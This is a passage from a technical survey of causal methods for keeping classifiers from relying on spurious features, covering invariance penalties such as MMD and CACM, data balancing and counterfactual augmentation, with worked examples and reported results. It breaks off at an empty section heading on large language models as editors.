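Veitch and colleagues split the input into three parts according to their causal links with the label and the attribute.

| Part of the text | Film reviews (the rating affects the text) | Product reviews (the text affects "helpful" votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part: the attribute does not affect it | Praise that suits any genre, such as "superb" | Clear information about how the shoes fit |
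| Attribute-only part: no causal link with the label | Words such as "haunted", which show only the genre | Cheerful words that do not influence voters |
| Shared part: linked to both | "The funniest film of the year" | Extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds, which makes the review more useful |

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the part of the text that the attribute Z does not affect. This part must exist, which Veitch and colleagues prove whenever Z takes discrete values, but it does not have to be located in the text. The graph shows how this part relates to Z in the data, and an invariant predictor's output must relate to Z in the same way.

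In the anti-causal film example, the rating causes the unaffected part, and confounding or selection associates the rating with the genre. This creates a path from genre through rating to the unaffected part, and holding the rating fixed blocks it. The other path, genre → shared part ← rating → unaffected part, is blocked by the collider at the shared part and also by holding the rating fixed. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning its output is independent of the genre among reviews with the same rating.

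In the causal product example, the attribute Z is the review's sentiment, and the type of product is a confounder. One path is sentiment ← product type → votes ← unaffected part, and another runs through the shared part. The votes are a collider on both paths, so both are closed as long as we do not hold the votes fixed. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, with nothing held fixed.

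Selection changes which independence the penalty should enforce for causal data. If a dataset leaves out negative reviews with few votes, looking only at the remaining reviews opens the path sentiment → selection ← votes ← unaffected part. Holding the votes fixed closes this path and gives f(X) ⊥ Z | Y again, but it also opens the path sentiment → shared part → votes ← unaffected part. The theorem therefore requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that, given the unaffected part and the sentiment, the rest of the text adds no information about the votes. It also rules out confounding, because holding the votes fixed would open the path through the product type. If a causal dataset has both confounding and selection, neither independence holds in general.

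A predictor that ignores the attribute can satisfy independence given the label but badly violate marginal independence. Suppose 70% of comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews have good ratings, and a predictor labels 90% of well-rated reviews and 20% of badly rated ones "good", whatever the genre. It then labels 69% of comedy reviews and 41% of horror reviews "good". To bring those two figures together, the model would have to adjust its predictions by genre or discard information about the rating.

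The opposite mistake is possible with product reviews. Suppose half of all reviews are clear, whatever their sentiment. Each review has a 20% chance of being labeled "helpful", plus 40 percentage points if it is clear and 30 if it is positive. A predictor that uses only clarity selects half the positive reviews and half the negative ones. Among reviews labeled "helpful", however, it selects 64% of the positive ones and 75% of the negative ones. A penalty that compares reviews with the same label would therefore penalize this predictor, even though it does not use sentiment.

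Fairness research uses the same two conditions. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds, and counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness implies either demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on the causal structure. They leave open whether that is a sound ethical basis for choosing between the two.

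### The penalty as a formula

To turn an independence condition into a penalty, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions of predictions are. Comparing averages is not enough. Predictions that are all 0.5 have the same average as predictions split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions instead. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two predictions are, and checks whether predictions from the same group are more alike on average than predictions from different groups:

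MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two predictions must be to count as similar. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) explains that this kernel is "characteristic", meaning it gives every distribution a unique representation. The MMD is therefore zero only if P and Q are identical.

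For a binary label and a binary attribute, the two penalties of Veitch and colleagues are:

Marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

Conditional penalty = Σ<sub>y</sub> MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y))

The marginal penalty is zero when the model's output f(X) is independent of the attribute Z, and the conditional penalty is zero when the two are independent given the label Y. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus one of these penalties multiplied by a weight λ. The algorithm estimates the penalty on each small batch of examples. It needs Z only during training, because the finished model takes only X as input. The conditional penalty also requires examples of every combination of Y and Z.

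The marginal penalty is appropriate for causal data with confounding, while the conditional penalty is appropriate for anti-causal data and for causal data with selection if the association is purely spurious. In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, models were more robust when trained with the penalty that matched the causal structure.

### Satisfying the condition does not guarantee invariance

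Every invariant predictor satisfies the matching independence condition, but a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant. Independence constrains only the distribution of scores, so opposite effects on individual examples can cancel. For example, a classifier might raise the scores of comedies in long reviews and lower them by the same amount in short ones. If half of all reviews are long, regardless of genre and rating, its scores could have the same distribution for every genre, even though changing the genre would change every score.

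Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the condition guarantees little. When the attribute and the prediction are both binary, each example belongs to one of four types: the prediction is always 0, is always 1, copies the attribute or reverses it. If the prediction is 1 half the time for either value of the attribute, half the examples could be "always 0" and half "always 1", so that changing the attribute would never change a prediction. But half could instead be "copy" and half "reverse", so that changing the attribute would change every prediction. Both cases produce the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independences puts any lower limit on how often a binary prediction would stay the same.

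They also prove that in almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by the attribute. If the attribute affects every variable, only a constant prediction is invariant. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. An exception requires probabilities or effects to match exactly, which might happen by design in a real dataset. The result is still a reason not to infer invariance from a low penalty.

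Veitch and colleagues add that independence can hold by accident if the training data lack some values of the attribute, or if the graph omits a common cause of the attribute and the input. They consider the condition roughly the closest proxy for invariance that observational data allow. Invariance can be checked directly with edited examples, and in their tests the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to edits.

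*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) sets a weaker target called causal stability. It requires that the label not influence the prediction through the recorded spurious attributes, whether these are confounders, effects of the label or products of selection. *DISCO* proves that, for anti-causal data with every such attribute recorded, it is sufficient to make the prediction independent of the attributes given the label. If a confounder is not recorded, it can still affect the predictions.

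### When the invariant predictor is the best choice

Veitch and colleagues consider target distributions that have the same causal graph and label frequencies as the training data, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the selection rule. For anti-causal data, they prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor on every such target. This holds because the label frequencies stay the same, and so does the way each label shapes the part of the input that the spurious feature doesn't affect.

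Causal data need more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, and there must be either selection or confounding, but not both. With confounding, the confounder and the unaffected part must also have additive effects on the label. This fails if, for example, book buyers care about clarity and clothing buyers do not, because the relationship between clarity and votes would then differ between a site that sells mainly books and one that sells mainly clothes.

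These results compare invariant predictors only with each other. A predictor that is not invariant can be better in every target environment, because invariance discards the shared part of the input even when it is reliable. Suppose the model's only input is the phrase "the funniest film of the year", which appears in all reviews of good comedies and in no other reviews. The phrase indicates a good film whatever the mix of genres. But it would disappear if the film were a tragedy, so the only invariant predictor ignores it and predicts the average rating.

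If the association is purely spurious, the shared part adds nothing and this drawback disappears. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor then has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors, provided that each value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. Any predictor that uses the attribute to lower its error when the attribute and label agree has a higher error when their association reverses.

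The split into three parts also assumes that the unaffected part and the attribute are related only through the links in the graph. The two may share a cause that the graph omits. For example, experienced critics might write more clearly and also review more dramas. The penalty would then remove some information about clarity along with the information about genre.

### Several attributes at once

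Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the approach to datasets with several spurious attributes. In their main graph, the core features X<sub>c</sub> cause the label Y, and the core features and the attributes together produce the input. An attribute A can then have one of four relationships with the label:

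| Type of attribute | Example | Path from core features to attribute | Condition on the core features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: no association with the label | The hospital that prepared a tissue slide, when predicting tumours | None, except through the image, a collider | X<sub>c</sub> ⊥ A, with or without holding Y fixed |
| Causal: the label affects the attribute | The background in Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers chose backgrounds by type of bird | X<sub>c</sub> → Y → A | X<sub>c</sub> ⊥ A given Y |
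| Confounded: they share a cause | The region shown in a satellite image, when predicting land use | X<sub>c</sub> → Y ← common cause → A | X<sub>c</sub> ⊥ A |
| Selected: entry into the dataset depends on both | Sentiment, if the dataset omits negative reviews with few votes | X<sub>c</sub> → Y → selection ← A | X<sub>c</sub> ⊥ A given Y |

For selected attributes, Kaur and colleagues also assume that the core features fully determine the label, or that any noise in the label is unrelated to the features that drive selection. The condition for a confounded attribute depends on the direction of the first arrow, which runs from the core features to the label. If the label caused the core features instead, the label would no longer be a collider, and we would have to hold it fixed, as in the film example.

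The conditions change again if the core features differ between environments, as when one hospital treats more women than another. The environment then links the core features to the attribute, so only conditions that also hold the environment fixed remain valid. Kaur and colleagues therefore recommend comparing examples within the same environment when in doubt.

Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor's error can stay the same when the association between attribute and label changes only if the predictor satisfies every condition in the table that applies to its dataset. For a confounded attribute, f(X) ⊥ A is valid and f(X) ⊥ A | Y is not, while for a causal or selected attribute the reverse is true. An algorithm that always enforces the same condition will therefore fail on some graph, even with only one attribute. Many well-known methods enforce a fixed condition, and Kaur and colleagues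 offer this as an explanation for why methods that do well on one benchmark often fail on another.

Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) has two phases. In the first, the user states each attribute's type and the algorithm looks up the corresponding condition. If the dataset does not fit the standard graph, the user supplies a full causal graph instead, and the algorithm uses d-separation to check whether each observed variable is independent of the core features. If a variable is not independent, the algorithm searches for other variables that make it independent when held fixed.

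In the second phase, CACM adds an MMD penalty for each attribute to the ordinary training loss, each with its own strength. For a causal attribute, the penalty is

Σ<sub>e</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> MMD(P(φ(X) | A=a<sub>i</sub>, Y=y, E=e), P(φ(X) | A=a<sub>j</sub>, Y=y, E=e)),

where E is the environment and φ(X) is the model's internal representation of the input. For a confounded attribute, the sum over labels disappears. The number of comparisons grows quickly: an attribute with five values, a label with five values and two environments require 10 × 5 × 2 = 100, and each needs enough examples for a reliable estimate. In one test, Kaur and colleagues used pictures of toys whose lighting depended on the type of toy and whose camera angle did not. CACM compared different lightings within each type of toy, but did not separate the toys by type when it dealt with the angle. It was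 more accurate than methods with one fixed condition.

### Which types the data can reveal

A statistical test on the training data can distinguish independent attributes from the other three types, because only independent attributes have no association with the label. Distinguishing causal, confounded and selected attributes is harder. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for the special case where the dataset records all the attributes, those associated with the label are all of the same type, and the core features have the same distribution in every environment. If the label is independent of the environment given the attributes, those attributes are selected. Otherwise, they are causal if the input is independent of the environment given both the attributes and the label, and confounded if it is not.

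When the core features may differ between environments, observed data cannot distinguish the three types, so someone has to choose the type based on how the data were collected. Choosing is easier than drawing a full graph but still takes judgement. Kaur and colleagues call region a confounded attribute in satellite images because easy access led to too many pictures of certain places. They reason that nobody chose a region because of its land use, which rules out the causal and selected types. For online comments, they expect mentions of demographic groups to be confounded with toxicity because "there could be biases". If those biases instead affected which comments entered the dataset, the attribute would be selected and would need the other penalty.

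### Shortcuts that resemble unrecorded concepts

Other penalties do not require a record of the spurious attribute. They shrink the model coefficients that seem less trustworthy. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested several of these, but not the MMD penalties, in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*

The inputs of a linear model can be divided into three groups: known concepts, which experts have identified as causes of the label; unknown concepts, which also cause the label but haven't been recorded; and shortcuts. A pre-trained network extracts the unknown concepts and shortcuts from the raw input without distinguishing between them. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of their coefficients and tends to set many to zero. The L2 penalty adds up the squares and tends to spread weight across similar features. EYE combines the two penalties, and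 causal effect regularisation is a version of L2 that penalises a feature more if its estimated effect on the label is small.

In simulations, all four methods worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts, because the model could get the same information from those concepts, which L1 and L2 do not penalise. L1, L2 and EYE failed when the shortcut was also correlated with unknown concepts. Their ability to suppress it declined rapidly as Hong and colleagues raised this correlation from 0 to 0.5.

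Suppose the label equals an unknown concept and the shortcut is a perfect copy of that concept in training. The L1 penalty is the same whichever of the two the model uses. L2 gives each a coefficient of 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1², so half of the prediction depends on the shortcut. If the shortcut were a near-perfect copy, unpenalized regression with enough data would give it a coefficient close to zero, and L2 would increase the model's reliance on it. Hong and colleagues state a proposition that L2 never increases the shortcut's coefficient, but in their own simulation, L1, L2 and EYE all increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

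Causal effect regularisation still worked in these simulations, but it had a large advantage because Hong and colleagues set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1. Those values almost identify the feature to remove. With real data, someone would have to estimate the effects, and Hong and colleagues warn that poor estimates can lead the model to rely on the shortcut.

Shrinking coefficients can also remove core features. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, penalties strong enough to suppress a shortcut based on negation words also made the model less accurate. The penalties worked on Colored MNIST at suitable strengths. In neural networks with several layers, the methods failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

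### Newer methods

The MMD penalty compares groups, so it does not suit a continuous attribute such as a patient's age, but several later penalties can handle one. *CIRCE*, introduced in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), enforces independence from the attribute given the label, with a third as many regressions as an earlier kernel method. Kavak and colleagues instead use conditional distance correlation, which measures whether, among examples with similar labels, pairs with similar attributes also have similar predictions. This penalty can handle several attributes at once, and their faster version needs memory that grows with the square of the batch size rather than its cube.

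On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 73.0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on an unbiased test set. The conditional MMD penalty reached 85.3%, the faster distance-correlation penalty 87.4%, and CIRCE 89.4%. Ordinary training on unbiased data reached 90.8%. Kavak and colleagues chose each method's settings on an unbiased validation set, which a practitioner may not have.

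Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, found much smaller gains on text. They combined documents from two sources, such as two hospitals, so that the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and then reversed the imbalance in the test data. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by label and source, averaged over three datasets, was 57% with ordinary training and 58% with an MMD penalty. Their theory calls for independence given the label, but an adversarial method that enforces this condition scored only 56%. Simple resampling did better than all three. Runs often differed by several points, so these results do not rank the penalties reliably.

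*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) proposes a method that needs no recorded attribute. The method treats the dimensions of a learned representation that correlate most strongly with the label as candidate shortcuts. It could therefore penalise a core feature that predicts the label better than the shortcut does.

Another approach is to generate the missing counterfactual examples. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a generative model to change an effect in an image and penalises any resulting change in the prediction of its cause. The penalty applies to each example separately, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out, but the method relies on the assumed graph and the quality of the generated images.

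Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model alone and correct its predictions afterwards. A second language model rewrites each text once for every value of the shortcut, for instance by changing the gender of the person in a biography. The trained model classifies every version, and the method averages the results:

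f(x) = Σ<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s</sub>(x) M(x<sub>s</sub>)

Here M(x<sub>s</sub>) is the model's prediction for the version of x with shortcut value s, and w<sub>s</sub>(x) is its weight. The analysis assumes anti-causal data in which the label-relevant content and the shortcut are independent given the label. Each value of the shortcut then multiplies the odds of the label by a constant.

Suppose that the content alone implies an 80% chance that a biography describes a surgeon, or odds of 4 to 1. In training, 80% of surgeons were men, as were 20% of the others. The male version therefore multiplies the odds by 4, giving 94%, and the female version divides them by 4, giving 50%. Averaging the two equally gives 72%, whichever version is the original. This is too low, but biographies are still ranked correctly from most to least likely to describe a surgeon. The ideal weights are the probabilities,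 in the training data, that a biography with this content describes a man or a woman. Here these are 68% and 32%, which give exactly 80%.

The ideal weights depend on the training data, which a user of the model usually cannot see. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each rewritten text, and use equal weights if diagnostic tests suggest the estimates are unreliable. On two text benchmarks and six language models, this procedure outperformed other corrections applied at test time. In many cases it performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced.

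## When does changing the training data remove a spurious feature?

Instead of constraining the model with a penalty, researchers can change the training data so that the spurious feature stops predicting the label, and then train by ERM as usual. Balancing changes how much each existing example counts. Counterfactual augmentation adds edited examples in which the attribute is different but the label is the same. Balancing requires a record of the attribute, augmentation requires a way to make believable edits, and both depend on the causal graph.

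### Balancing the label and the attribute

Joint balancing gives every example with label Y and attribute Z the weight

w(Y, Z) = P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

This is how common the combination would be if label and attribute were independent, divided by how common it is. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 60% show cows and 50% have grass:

| Photograph | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
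| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.67 | 300 |
| Cow on sand | 150 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 2 | 300 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 4 | 200 |
| Camel on sand | 350 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.35 = 0.57 | 200 |

Before weighting, 90% of the pictures with grass and 30% of those with sand show a cow. After weighting, the figure is 60% for both, so the background alone doesn't help predict the animal.

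A practitioner can multiply each example's loss by its weight, resample the data in proportion to the weights, drop examples from common groups, or repeat examples from rare ones. All of these methods need some examples of every combination of label and spurious feature. They also make the data less informative, because 50 pictures of camels on grass now count as much as 200, which magnifies their quirks. The weighted dataset's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 580 equally weighted pictures.

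Class balancing only gives each label the same total weight. It doesn't need a record of the attribute, but it leaves the association between label and attribute in place and can make the attribute's distribution more uneven. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give a case in which a quarter of the examples have label 1. All of those have the attribute, as do a third of the rest, so half of all examples have it. After class balancing, two-thirds do.

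### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that, for some causal graphs but not others, joint balancing acts as an intervention that deletes the path between label and attribute and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

Reweighting works for the film reviews, provided that genre and rating affect different words in the text. The weights depend only on genre and rating, so the mix of texts within each combination of the two stays the same. Reweighting therefore removes the link between genre and rating without changing how the rating affects the praise in a review.

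It is wrong for the product reviews, where the "helpful" votes come after the text. Weighting by an effect of the text is a form of selection, and here it creates a new association between clarity and sentiment. In the previous section's invented reviews, half were clear, whatever their sentiment. If half the reviews are positive, then after joint balancing, 43% of the positive reviews and 56% of the negative ones are clear. This happens because positive reviews without a "helpful" label are scarce, so they get extra weight, and most of them are unclear.

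In general, the distribution of the core feature C in the balanced data is

Q(C | Z) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(C | Z, Y=y) P(Y=y).

This varies with Z unless C is independent of Z given the label. That independence fails because the label is a collider in the causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. After balancing, they detected no association between the label and the attribute (p = 0.34) but a clear one between the core feature and the attribute (p < 0.0001).

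They also give two conditions under which balancing works. Given the attribute, the part of the input that the attribute affects must be independent of the label and of the rest of the input. Given the label, the rest of the input must be independent of the attribute. When both conditions hold, the best predictor on the balanced data has the same error however strongly the label and attribute are associated, and no predictor does better. Anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious association meet these conditions, but most causal tasks do not.

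### Results on four graphs

Schrouff and colleagues built a dataset for each of four graphs. The table's third column gives accuracy on new data from the model's training distribution, which is balanced for a balanced model. The last two columns use test data in which the spurious attributes are not associated with the label.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy, own distribution | Accuracy, no association | Worst group |
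|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one spurious attribute | Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, one spurious attribute | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Product reviews | Class-balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Product reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, second attribute left unbalanced | Jointly balanced on the first | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, entangled features | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

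The first task was to tell digits below 5 from the others. Red or blue noise covered the top of each image, and it was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. Balancing worked as the theory predicts. A linear classifier identified the noise colour from the original network's internal representation 99.6% of the time. With the balanced network, accuracy was 48.6%, no better than guessing.

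The second task was to predict whether readers had found a clothing review helpful. The researchers attached "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the", and linked the choice of suffix to the label through a hidden variable. Joint balancing made the model fairer between suffixes, but when each model was tested on its own distribution, its accuracy was 8.4 points lower than with class balancing. This gap overstates the accuracy lost, because the class-balanced model could still use the suffix on its own distribution. Where the suffix was uninformative, joint balancing was 2.5 points more accurate.

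For the third graph, the images also had a green cross on the left or the right, and its position was associated with the label. When the data was balanced on noise colour alone, the model could still use the cross. This is usual in practice, since few datasets record every attribute associated with the label.

In the fourth graph, the features are entangled because one part of the input depends on both the label and the attribute. The noise was blue if the digit was high, if the attribute was 1, or both. In the balanced data, the label and attribute were independent, but red noise still guaranteed a low label. In the test data, red noise also appeared on high digits. A model that always predicts a low label from red noise gets all of those high digits wrong, which would explain the 0.0%.

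Schrouff and colleagues show with a calculation why independence between label and attribute is not enough here. In their example, the label and attribute are independent fair coin tosses, and the input is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The best predictor gives label 1 a probability of 2/3 when the input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its average prediction is 2/3 when the attribute is 1 and 1/3 when the attribute is 0.

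### Adding a penalty after balancing

A practitioner who gets poor results from balancing might add one of the independence penalties from the previous section. But a penalty chosen to fit the assumed graph can be wrong for the balanced data if they no longer follow that graph.

The product reviews are such a case. Under their causal graph, predictions should be independent of sentiment, but balancing has made clarity correlated with sentiment, so the penalty pushes the model to discard information about clarity. Schrouff and colleagues saw this on their reviews with suffixes. On the original data, medium and strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant regardless of how strongly the suffix was associated with the label. On the balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant, and overall accuracy was lower than on the original data at similar penalty strengths.

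In the anti-causal tasks, the penalty makes predictions independent of the attribute given the label. It changed little on the digits with one attribute, because balancing had already fixed the problem there. On the entangled digits it markedly improved worst-group accuracy, and in theory the penalty alone would have been enough. With the green cross present, it lowered worst-group accuracy to chance. The researchers suspect that the model came to rely on the cross alone, since the penalty discourages the use of any feature associated with noise colour.

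They then trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where no one knows the full graph. About half the women and 7% of the men are blond. On balanced test data, a network trained on the original photographs reached 79.1% accuracy overall and 31.4% in the worst group. Balancing the training data raised these figures to 83.9% and 67.4%, and pre-training on a large image collection raised them further, to 87.4% and 72.6%. A penalty on the original data made predictions almost exactly independent of gender given hair colour, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. Schrouff and colleagues infer, by analogy with the green cross, that there is another confounder. The evidence for one is weak, because they found no major correlation between hair colour and any other recorded attribute in the balanced data.

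### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual augmentation tries to supply the missing combinations instead of giving more weight to rare ones. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, write the training objective as

(1 / NK) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> ℓ(h(x<sub>i</sub>(c)), y<sub>i</sub>),

where h is the model, ℓ its loss, N the number of examples and K the number of attribute values. The text x<sub>i</sub>(c) is example i as it would have been with attribute value c. If the edits are exact, this equals, given enough data, the loss in a world where the attribute is independent of the label. For anti-causal data with a purely spurious attribute, the best classifier in that world also has the lowest worst-case error.

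An edit therefore makes a causal claim, which depends on what changes and what stays:

| Edit | Causal claim |
|---|---|
| Swap identity words in an online comment and keep its toxicity label | The words express only the group mentioned, and the comment would be equally toxic about another group |
| Rewrite a medical note in another caregiver's style and keep the diagnosis | Style depends on the caregiver, and the facts in the note do not |
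| Change "eating" to "drinking" so that a sentence no longer follows from another | The changed word decides the label, and the rest of the sentence does not depend on it |
| Paste a bird onto another bird's background and keep the first bird's label | The cut-out contains the whole core feature, and the background has no bearing on the species |

Rules take little effort to apply but cover only the words on a list. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* describes one earlier system that used a predefined set of 50 tokens. Human editors can handle more, but their instructions may leave the causal claim unclear. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of revising a text for readers in another country. The editor should change the subject matter as well as the wording only if the country affects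 what the text is about.

Feder and colleagues compared augmentation with reweighting. Their error bound for reweighting gets worse as the association between label and attribute gets stronger. The bound for augmentation does not, but it includes the average distance between the edited texts and the true counterfactuals. Augmentation therefore needs less data when the edits are good.

They tested this on hospital notes, where patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers. To estimate the discharge summary a patient would have received from another caregiver, they found a similar patient who started with the same caregiver and then switched. They represented the notes as vectors, subtracted the similar patient's earlier note from that patient's final summary, and added the difference to the first patient's earlier note. This assumes the switch would have had the same effect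 on both patients. On notes from other hospitals, precision in identifying medical conditions rose by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

A second test used restaurant reviews in which mentioning food was correlated with the rating. When that correlation changed at test time, ordinary training reached 64% accuracy and reweighting reached 68%. Training on rewrites by a language model reached 75% when the prompt included reviews matched on their ratings. Simply asking the language model for more examples lowered accuracy to 62%, so the gain didn't come from extra text alone.

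### Steering an image generator

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to do this for photographs in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*. In their graph, a hidden confounder affects both the label and "nuisances" such as viewpoint and background. They used a generator that produces an image of any requested category from random noise. Some directions in the generator's internal features change the viewpoint or background in a similar way for every category. They shifted images along 60 such directions by random amounts, drawn from the same distribution for every category, so that the shifts carried no information about the label.

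Sampling images from the generator without steering would not remove the spurious correlations, because a generator that has learned the training distribution reproduces them. Mao and colleagues tested this by training classifiers only on generated images. Accuracy on real photographs was at most 42.7% with unsteered images and 45.1% with steered ones.

They also added the generated images to ordinary training data and tested on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. A small network reached 20.5% accuracy without generated images, 20.6% with unsteered ones and 22.1% with steered ones. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%. For a larger network, the best version of the method raised ObjectNet accuracy from 30.0% to 34.7%. But mixup, which blends pairs of training images and uses no causal graph, reached 34.3%, so most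 of that gain is possible without the intervention.

The method can change only the nuisances that the generator has learned to vary. Mao and colleagues accept that such interventions are partial, but prove that these interventions can still narrow the range of possible values for P(y | do(x)).

### Edits that change too little

In most hand-edited text datasets, editors change each example as little as possible to flip its label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this can make a model ignore useful words. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating pizza. An editor changes "The two children are eating something" to "The two children are drinking something", which contradicts the premise. Every other word now appears equally often with both labels, so a simple model gives those words no weight. One of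 them is "two", which the model would need to recognize that "The three children are eating something" also contradicts the premise.

In a linear model with several core features and one group of spurious features, training recovers the ideal predictor if the edits to the training data change every core feature and leave the spurious ones alone. If the edits change only some core features, training treats the unedited core features as spurious too. For example, if the core and spurious signals are equally strong and the edits change a quarter of the core signal, measured by its squared size, the mean squared distance from the ideal predictor's output is 0.30 with the edits, compared with 0.17 without augmentation.

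Joshi and He then trained language models on 1,400 sentence pairs, using one type of edit at a time. The table gives accuracy on test pairs made with three types of edit:

| Training data | Words substituted | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, no edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word substitutions | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
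| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models did best on the type of edit they were trained on, and often did worse than the unedited baseline on other types. Training on phrase replacement transferred better, perhaps because it is a broad category that overlaps with the others. On a question-answering dataset, training on word substitutions improved accuracy on all five types of edit, so narrow edits are not always harmful. Including more types of edit, with the amount of data fixed, raised accuracy on a different language-inference dataset.

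Human editors can also introduce shortcuts. If they often insert "not" to create a contradiction, the word becomes a better predictor of contradiction. Joshi and He found that the edited data strengthened this negation bias, along with a bias towards predicting agreement when the sentences share words. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) keeps the existing edits and adds two training constraints meant to stop the model from relying only on the edited words. For images, *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) proposes generating edits for every core feature.

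Moving a spurious feature in the right direction but not far enough is a milder error. In simulations, Feder and colleagues moved the spurious features only part of the way to their new values. Accuracy fell when the spurious association was strong, but even edits that covered about a fifth of the distance gave higher accuracy than reweighting.

### Edits that change too much, or the wrong thing

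Image generators learn which attributes go together, so changing one often changes others. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) describes how a generator may fail to add a moustache to a woman's face, or may remove features it associates with women. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) makes the same point about newer models that edit images from text instructions. A prompt does not specify a causal graph, so the model relies on correlations in its training data.

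Such errors put wrong labels into the training set. Suppose a generator edits 100 images of blond women to show men, but also darkens the hair in 40 of them. The dataset now contains 40 images of dark-haired men labeled "blond".

A stronger edit can make this worse. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that strengthening an edit to a face, such as adding a smile, also amplified attributes that should have stayed the same. Setting the strength separately for different groups of attributes substantially reduced these side effects. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some changes made by fast image editors are too weak to see clearly, while others alter gender along with hair colour. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the speed and quality of edits as the main obstacle to using them for training.

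Someone editing the data may also target the wrong feature. One shortcut is to find the pixels that an ERM model relies on most, assume they are spurious and mask them. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets. In Waterbirds, the model relied more on the bird than on the background, so masking would have removed the core feature. In a dataset that pairs each object with a handwritten digit, the model relied more on the digit, which was the spurious part.

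The paper's own method cuts out the region the model relies on and combines it with the rest of an image from another class. It tries assuming that this region is causal, then that the rest of the image is, and keeps the assumption that gives better results on validation data. The causal knowledge therefore comes from the validation data, and can be wrong if those data contain the same spurious association. The method also works only when the spurious feature occupies its own part of the image, so it cannot separate a digit from its colour.

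Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also mask the regions a model relies on, but they do so because they want it to recognise a swan, for example, by its neck or wings when its head is hidden. Their largest reported accuracy gains were 5.7 points in distribution and 18.0 points on artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. Since the masks can cover core features as well as spurious ones, these gains support training models to use more evidence, but do not show that spurious features were the problem.

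### Large language models as editors

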